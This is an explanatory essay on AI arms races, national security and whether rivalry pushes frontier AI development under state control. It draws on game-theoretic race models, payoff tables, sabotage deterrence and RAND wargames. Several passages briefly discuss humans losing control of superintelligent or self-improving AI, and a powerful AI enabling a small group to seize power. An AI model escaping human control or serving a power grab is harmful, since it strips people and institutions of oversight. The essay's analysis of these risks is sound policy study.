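# Arms races, national security and the centralisation of AI development

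## The claim and its parts

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains from being ahead, and so has a reason to move faster than it otherwise would. Many people who write about AI policy believe that such races push the most advanced AI into fewer hands, and that worries about national security then bring those hands under the state. They disagree about what to do. Some want the government to take charge early, in a single guarded project, while others want it to stay out, or want the race to stop altogether. The story underneath is much the same, though, and it has five links:

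1. Rivalry raises spending and speed.
2. As the most advanced models grow in scale, fewer developers can afford to compete.
3. Security concerns add secrecy, export limits and privileged access for governments and approved firms.
4. Concentrated capability prompts demands for public control.
5. Public control changes the race in turn.

The chain is less certain than it may sound. If each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. This figure is only illustrative, because the links are not really independent and some could be skipped. For example, a government that has just suffered a bad cyberattack might take control of an industry of twenty firms as readily as one of three.

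### Terms

Training a modern AI model takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private firms may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without help from their own government. Some developers give their weights away, which makes their models "open-weight". A frontier developer is a firm or agency, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

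Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A country could reach AGI and still be years from superintelligence, but some definitions mix the two. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It then adds that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence.

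American official language has since made this worse. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence"; the full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term keeps the old statutory meaning, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define, and which therefore includes spam filters. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* describes Jay Clayton as head of a White House "Super Intelligence Force", but the name is not evidence that superintelligence in the researchers' sense exists or is near.

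### Two races and three kinds of centralisation

Firms race for customers, investors and staff, while states race for military and economic strength. The two races are distinct but overlap, because American and Chinese firms build most of the models that their governments care about. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts US private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Private firms therefore paid for most of the American lead over China, and the state can use that lead only on terms that the firms accept or that it can impose. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such terms, concerning surveillance and autonomous weapons, in late 2025 and early 2026.

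One race can also end while the other continues. A merger of all the American frontier developers, for example, would end the race among them without ending the race with China.

"Centralisation" means a fall in the number of independent actors who hold something, which can be compute, capability or the power to make decisions. Suppose a country has five AI firms, each with a fifth of the compute and an equally good model. The government then passes a law that forbids firms from releasing a new model until one ministry approves it. Economists can measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Here the result is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 both before and just after the law passes, because the distribution of compute and capability hasn't changed. But one minister can now block the release of every new model in the country. The firms still choose what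 to train and what to use internally, so a claim that decisions have become centralised should specify which decisions.

Real shares of compute and notable models also differ, though less neatly. By Segal's count, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. But China produced 15, or 26 per cent, of the 58 notable models he lists for the United States, China and Europe in 2024. This only weakly suggests that compute does not determine capability, because the dates do not match and "notable" is a loose category.

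### What would count against each link

The claim about rivalry is that developers spend more, or test less, because a competitor is close behind them. High spending alone does not show this, since a monopolist who expected rich customers would also build data centres. The claim would be doubtful if budgets and release dates followed customer demand and chip supply but did not change when a rival pulled ahead or fell back. Evidence that a developer with a long lead hurried just as much would also count against it. For states, the equivalent evidence would be programmes that kept the same size and pace whatever governments learned about programmes abroad.

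The claim that scale reduces the number of competitors fails if poorer or later entrants keep reaching the frontier, and there is already some evidence against it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and perform close to the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI.

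The lawmakers also allege that much of this Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The allegation helps their case, since they want Chinese models out of federal systems. If it is right, many developers can follow the frontier cheaply but very few can afford to advance it, so the link to centralisation holds only for frontier development.

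The claim that security concerns lead to secrecy and export limits would be weaker if governments treated frontier AI as an ordinary product, letting companies sell chips to rivals, publish their best weights and release new models to officials and the public at the same time. It would also be weaker if export controls had no effect in practice. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report, the Commission judged in 2026 that export restrictions are the main reason China still lags in compute. It also found that Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other third countries, which the US Commerce Department has since issued a rule to block. It is unclear whether Washington will keep tightening its controls. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* set out a choice between strict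 enforcement and a transactional approach to China, and described something in between as more likely. If officials trade chip controls away for other concessions, security pressure leads to restrictions much less consistently than the claim assumes.

Demands for public control exist, but it is less clear whether concentration causes them. Concentration clearly motivates Ackerman (2026), who complains in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that "oligarchs" hold a weapon of mass destruction. Its role is less clear in the case of Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* presents her appeal as a response to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that humans could lose control of self-improving systems. That could happen with fifty laboratories as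 well as with five. Ordinary voters may have other concerns. Hindustan Times links the American backlash to electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails. Adam Thierer offers the most general alternative explanation in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership. If he is right, the demands would have arisen without concentration, and they should be about as strong in periods and countries with many developers as in those with few.

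The last link, from public control back to the race, is nearly impossible to refute unless it specifies how public control would change the race. A ministry with a veto might slow everyone down, while a secret state project might speed them up. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that such a project would feed a militarised race with China that the United States might lose. Martell was the US Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so this is an insider's concern. Either prediction could turn out wrong. If the pace of development and the number of rivals stayed the same after the state stepped in, that would count against both.

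### A scale of public control

Public control means any arrangement, with or without public ownership, that lets a public body direct or veto how developers build or use advanced AI, and the degree of control can vary.

| Form | What the public body can do | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules for all developers and punish breaches | Every choice within the rules |
| Procurement terms | Attach conditions to what it buys | The right to refuse the contract |
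| Release controls | Delay or forbid the release or export of a model | Training and, usually, internal use |
| Equity | Share in the profits, and vote if its shares carry votes | Management, unless the state holds enough votes |
| Public provision | Supply compute or models of its own | Its own business, beside a public one |
| Single project | Direct a country's or alliance's frontier development in one organisation | Work below the frontier |
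| Nationalisation | Own the firm or run it completely | Nothing independent of the state |

The table's order is rough. A small stake without votes gives a government less power than a release veto does, although it sits lower in the table, and it gives no control in the sense above. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would allow this kind of stake, with the state sharing in the gains through a separate fund and having no say over what the models produce. He also thinks the nationalisation of AI "has already begun", because it starts with equity, subsidies, procurement and export controls. This uses the word too broadly. Nationalisation here means a transfer of ownership or of full operational control, and his American examples don't meet that definition. They are better called soft nationalisation, which is state influence over private developers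 through contracts, licences, export rules, equity or conditions of access, without taking the developers over.

A single project does not require nationalisation either. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. Read literally, the Act might let the government take up so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, while every firm stayed privately owned. People dispute whether that would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

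Some influence, such as lobbying a company's board, requires neither a statute nor shares and does not fit in the table. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied it directly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### How the idea reached government

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American officials and commentators began to discuss AI as a contest that the United States could lose. For some years they argued mostly about research budgets, talent and chips.

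The Commission went much further in November 2024, when the first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members voted for the report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had forecast a government project of this sort a few months earlier, but now an official body was asking for one. The two measures the commissioners specified were more modest than the name suggests. They were multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the things that AI development needs. A DX rating is the highest priority in the Defense Department's ordering system and obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. These measures would give several private firms public money and priority access to supplies, but would not create a single project, still less a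 nationalised one. The Commission's recommendations do not bind Congress.

Chessen and Martell answered in April 2025 that the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian, was the better model. They also rejected the premise that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology, which most benefits the country that uses it most widely. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether a central project was wise, but warned that a careless one could harm national security more than the status quo would.

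In 2026 the US government began to intervene in particular companies. Segal describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran, and an export order on Anthropic's models followed later in the year. In June, Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported on possible federal shareholdings, and by July, according to Kalash, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devoted a chapter to China's attempt to control AI production "from wafer to weights". Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though it is unclear what the new majorities will do about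 these issues.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence are relevant to these claims. Game theory can prove that a given set of payoffs leads to racing, but not that real developers face those payoffs. Simulation games, in which people act out a crisis, show how players behave when nothing real is at stake. Data on training costs and chip ownership can settle whether AI development is becoming more centralised, but are much less help in explaining why.

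Historical cases show that a mechanism has worked at least once, but the conclusion tends to depend heavily on which case is chosen. Chessen and Martell put the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 per cent of US national output a year each, yet draw opposite lessons from the two.

Official documents and polls record what people want or claim to believe. The Commission's recommendation is solid evidence that twelve American commissioners endorsed a race to AGI, but it does little to show that China is running one. Reports of what governments did to developers in 2025 and 2026 are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them, and the most direct ones concern one country under one president. Nobody can observe what the same firms would have done without the pressure.

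## What game theory says about races between developers and between states

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used it to ask how much safety a team of AI developers would give up to finish first. In their model, the amount depends mostly on how far ahead the leader is and how much the teams mind losing to each other.

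### How much safety a leader can afford

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

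A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number is μ. A team gains only one point by dropping every precaution, so skill decides most races when μ is large, and willingness to take risks decides them when μ is close to zero.

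The easiest version to solve is the one in which every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI would then work with roughly that probability. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value that the second team puts on that outcome. So the second team stays behind if

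s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or, rearranged, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader prefers more safety to less as long as it still wins, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 when e = 1, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. When e = 0.4, it can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and the risk falls to 50 per cent, although nobody's skill has changed.

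The average risk also depends on the number of teams. If μ = 1, the n capabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). If e = 1 too, average safety is also 1/(n + 1). The average risk is therefore 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five, which agrees with the general formula in the paper. Nobody knows e or μ for real developers, so these figures are not forecasts.

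There is some evidence that AI companies do respond to each other in this way. Miles Brundage's essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. It also reports that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

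Brundage accepts that faster testing partly reflects better procedures, but he doubts that this explains all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. A company with impatient customers and no close rival might also shorten its tests, so the written policies are better evidence than the faster testing.

### What the teams know about each other

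Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. They thought the second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
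|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams gamble, so a reckless team can win only when all of them are weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, a reckless team can win whenever the top two are close.

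However, the risk can also be lower when capabilities are public. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, it is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, which could increase enmity. The model is therefore not a simple argument for keeping AI progress secret.

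### What a merger would change

When teams know every team's capability or none, not even their own, each extra team raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. The average lead is longer when there are fewer teams, and teams that join forces no longer mind which of them succeeds. If only one team remains, it has no competitors and can choose total safety. This is the simplest theoretical argument for centralising the capability to build advanced AI.

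An exception in the model is that more teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the best of a larger group is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues expected this to be useful only in very specific situations.

A bigger problem is that the model compares a race of five random teams with a race of two random teams, whereas real mergers involve particular firms. Suppose three firms have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and e = 1. If the top two merge and keep the better capability, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and the risk falls from 90 to 60 per cent. But if the second and third merge and together reach 0.85, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95 per cent. The effect of a merger on risk therefore depends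 on whether it lengthens the lead, and a merger of followers may shorten it.

Foreign rivals can cancel the entire benefit of merging domestic firms. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, though they mention that it could vary. Suppose two American firms have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and an enmity of 0.4 towards each other, while a Chinese firm has a capability of 0.7 and an enmity of 1. By the same reasoning as before, the second American firm would stay behind as long as the leader's safety was no higher than 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The Chinese firm would stay behind only if the leader's safety was no higher than 0.2/1, or 0.2. Although the Chinese firm is further behind, it sets the limit because it minds losing more. The risk is therefore 80 per cent, and it stays the same if the two American firms merge without gaining capability.

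The model also leaves out what the winner does with a successful AI. A rival's victory lowers the losers' payoffs by e, but the model does not include people outside the teams, so a monopolist who used AI to extract money from the public or to seize power would count as a complete success. It also makes the strong assumption that total safety is achievable. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI safe, even a monopolist who starts a project with unlimited patience faces some risk.

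The model assumes a single race with one finishing line. If AI improves gradually and followers catch up within months, teams gain less from coming first, and so less from reducing safety to get there. Real companies also compete again at every release. They can punish a competitor that drops its precautions by dropping their own next time, and this threat may keep all of them more careful. The model also fixes the teams' capabilities from the start, so it gives a reason for rivals to reduce safety but not to spend more, which is the other half of the claim that rivalry drives the race.

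### Luck, laggards and safety research

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the trade between safety and performance but added luck. In their race between two states, a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

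The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches Armstrong's. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at m = 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the odds of winning.

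This changes the result about information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead settles the outcome. Openness about capabilities therefore lowers the risk in most races, compared with each state knowing only its own, and Armstrong's warning applies mainly to very decisive races.

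Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser also affects the outcome. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's contribution to safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety is then a public good, and each state has a reason to leave it to the other.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gain knowledge over time. Each must decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the dangers better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If it is capable and very hostile, it uses the technology despite the danger, and in that case catching up lowers the shared risk.

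This is quite different from Armstrong's result, in which a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one. It also makes policies that hold a rival back harder to judge. In this model, export controls that left a hostile state hopelessly far behind would reduce the risk, but controls that left it a little behind and desperate could increase it.

Safety research may also encourage risk-taking, which cancels some or all of its benefit. If a technology looks so dangerous that neither state will use it, making it somewhat safer may persuade one of them to try, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

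These models allow for bargains. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an interest in keeping such a pact even without an outside enforcer. But when being first is very valuable, the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard determines whether the pact can prevent a race.

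### Two dilemmas for states

Writers on international politics often reduce the choice to racing or holding back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
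| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. A promise to hold back is worth little in this game, since each state would gain by breaking it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with different payoffs:

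| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a state does best to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the remaining obstacle to restraint is each state's fear of holding back alone.

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 5, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses values of 10, 2, 1 and 0 for the same outcomes, which lowers the threshold to one ninth. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the value of p.

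Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to take the exact payoffs seriously, only their order. The order is enough to show that mutual restraint can be stable, but how much a government should trust its rival before holding back depends on the size of the payoffs.

They make three changes to get from the first table to the second. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate. With only these two changes, racing still has the same payoff as restraint if the other state holds back, and a higher one if the other state races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The case for restraint therefore depends on how much cooperation would achieve, which is the part of their argument with the least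 evidence.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present the case for it fairly. On this argument, a state should race if AGI is feasible soon, controlling it first brings a decisive strategic advantage, the state's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and another state is racing or soon will be. By 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

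Advocates can add that AGI might cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They can also say that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. And if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a small lead might quickly become a large one.

A government doesn't have to be optimistic about AI safety to find this persuasive. Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose racing, describe a United States that expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so if it cares above all about survival, it would build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per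 cent, which is a demanding but fairly concrete target for diplomats.

Critics mostly dispute the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a one-step lead in AI capability may never be enough to dominate a rival, and that a country might need to be many steps ahead. Such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal model weights, train their own models on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

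James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, has a more basic objection. He thinks AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right in an operation it could never test. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, the state that holds back alone is much better off than a payoff of 0 implies, and neither intensive racing nor preventive war makes much sense. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

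One objection is that an intelligence explosion could overwhelm all of these defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a reasonable argument against confidence in winning, but it doesn't rule winning out, and it would be less persuasive to a government that thought control was easy.

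Their answer about safety research is stronger. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of tests for deciding when a developer should stop, and these are of little use if the developer can't stop without losing the race. Some protections, such as new laws and agreements between governments, take time however capable the models are.

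Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They take no position on the case where a rival will race whatever happens, so they are less helpful to a government that is certain it faces one. Whether China is in fact racing is a question of evidence and cannot be settled with payoff tables.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the same collection as Fearon. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. A quick transition would shorten this period, provided governments could see roughly how much compute others used and how their models performed. AGI might then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold.

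Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not, so openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness reduces risk unless small leads are decisive, yet many who favour racing do so because they think a small lead could be decisive.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it rewards companies and governments for cutting corners. He and Kreps disagree partly about dates. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The dates matter for policy because hurrying would mean rushing through up to 30 years of uncertainty on Kreps's timeline, but only about two on Brundage's.

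### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake even if its advocates' main assumptions are correct. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require it to increase military power very suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

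On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have a reason to attack it before it succeeded, since afterwards it would be too late. A cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories might be enough, without nuclear weapons, and a government might gamble that the war would stay limited. If rivals could steal the research instead, the United States would lose its lead, but preventing the theft would give them more reason to use force.

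Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger, and reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win.
- It might hide the project, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

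The first rejection is too quick. A government might race precisely because its rivals have not understood yet but it expects they will, and it hopes to finish before they notice. The argument against this depends entirely on how hard it is to keep the project secret.

Even an undisturbed project could go wrong. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if humans lost control of it, and the sudden progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to develop controls. If humans did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. A coup would be easier, and courts and legislatures would have less power to stop it. This is a serious objection to an American project meant to defend liberal democracy, especially if the project is secret and centralised.

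Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states face a trust dilemma. An agreement not to build superintelligence could therefore work even with imperfect inspection, as long as each side thought the other was likely enough to comply. They believe inspection is feasible because the largest data centres are easy to see and look different from ordinary civilian computing. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train frontier models across many small sites or with much less compute.

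Here they rely on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. In their own essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are much gloomier about AI. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would need access to both. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware.

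The two positions do not quite contradict each other. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on all AI would fail, and want one that covers only superintelligence projects. But a company that trains ever larger commercial models might reach superintelligence without starting a separate project for it, and inspectors would then have nothing distinct to look for.

The argument also doesn't apply to a government that wants better AI for ordinary economic or military reasons and has never believed in a decisive advantage. Such a government would still compete, though it would have less reason to sacrifice safety for a few months' lead.

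### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes another way to avoid the race, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major power would be ready to disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. Each would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres physically only as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence first.

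Deterrence by threat of sabotage is attractive because it does not require trust. A state needs only to believe that its rivals are afraid and capable of carrying out the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threatening sabotage is far cheaper than an all-out race. The threat lowers the payoff from racing while others hold back, perhaps far enough to make mutual restraint stable.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage may not last. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and bombing can't destroy an algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI development without stopping it permanently. Cyber defences may also improve, perhaps because the projects use their own AI to find and repair weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only credible threat, and a state might fire on a data centre because of mistaken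 intelligence.

Deterrence also requires shared beliefs about what would provoke an attack. If one government doesn't realise that others consider its project intolerable, it may continue until they attack. Cold War governments threatened each other over missiles and warheads, which changed fairly slowly, but the frontier of AI moves every few months.

Finally, states in a tense stand-off might train AI systems to outwit and overpower a human enemy, which could make the systems more dangerous to everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that states might do so anyway.

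Supporters of deterrence can reply that an unrestrained race also risks nuclear escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not know which risk is greater, and they are undecided about deterrence but firmly in favour of cooperation. Sabotage might give diplomats more time to reach an agreement, but states that attack each other's data centres could equally destroy the trust an agreement would need.

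### A stronger competitor and an easier target

A government that wants to win would naturally consider pooling its country's resources. If five firms each have a fifth of the compute, a single project could use five times as much as any one firm. It could also bring together their best researchers and pay for security that no firm would buy alone. In Armstrong's model, pooling would increase Δ, the lead over foreign rivals, and allow the project to take more precautions.

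But the losing teams in that model never interfere with the winner. If they can attack, a long lead, which lets the leader be cautious, also gives them more reason to do so, particularly if they believe that the leader's success would leave them defenceless. Fearon thinks this belief is wrong. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in another of the essays from Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

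A large project is also easy to find. Rivals can watch the construction of its data centres from satellites, and Katzke and Futerman add that rivals can monitor its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Extreme security measures would tend to centralise the work further and expose more of it to a single attack. For example, destroying one site would remove a fifth of a country's frontier compute if five firms each trained models at their own site, but all of it if a national project had moved everything to one site.

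A single organisation could centralise decisions and spread its hardware across the country, which would make the project harder to destroy while leaving its leaders just as powerful. How well this works depends on whether developers can train the largest models across distant data centres. If they can, foreign inspectors will also find it harder to check whether the country is keeping an agreement.

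Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, and each creates a difficulty for a national project. The government could harden, hide or duplicate the facilities, but hiding them would add to the uncertainty that Kreps considers dangerous. It could threaten to retaliate, but it might not be able to prove who had sabotaged a cooling system or corrupted a training run. Or it could reassure its rivals by opening the project to them or sharing some of the technology. They would then have less reason to attack, but the government would give up part of the lead it built the project to gain.

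## What happens in simulation games and experiments

Game theorists decide what each side wants and then calculate what it should do. Designers of simulation games also set each side's aims, but they let players decide how to act. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, some participants play the United States and China while others play developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game therefore includes both the race between states and the race between firms, and players who run governments have to deal with companies that have their own aims.

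Such a game could produce a merger or a state takeover that no player had planned at the start. How often that happened would depend partly on the rules. If a government player can take over a company just by announcing it, takeovers will probably be more common than if the player must first persuade a sceptical Congress. To learn much from a game, one has to know which events the players chose and which the designers wrote.

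### A crisis in two turns

In a series of exercises about AGI, RAND asks participants to play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss options that their staffs have prepared, then recommend a course of action to the president. Each session lasts two hours, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. He says the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players a session.

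The scenario closest to the claim about races and centralisation is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe its two turns:

1. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The players have to judge whether that timeline is believable.
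2. A leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Now the players have to judge the company's claim as well, and decide what to offer.

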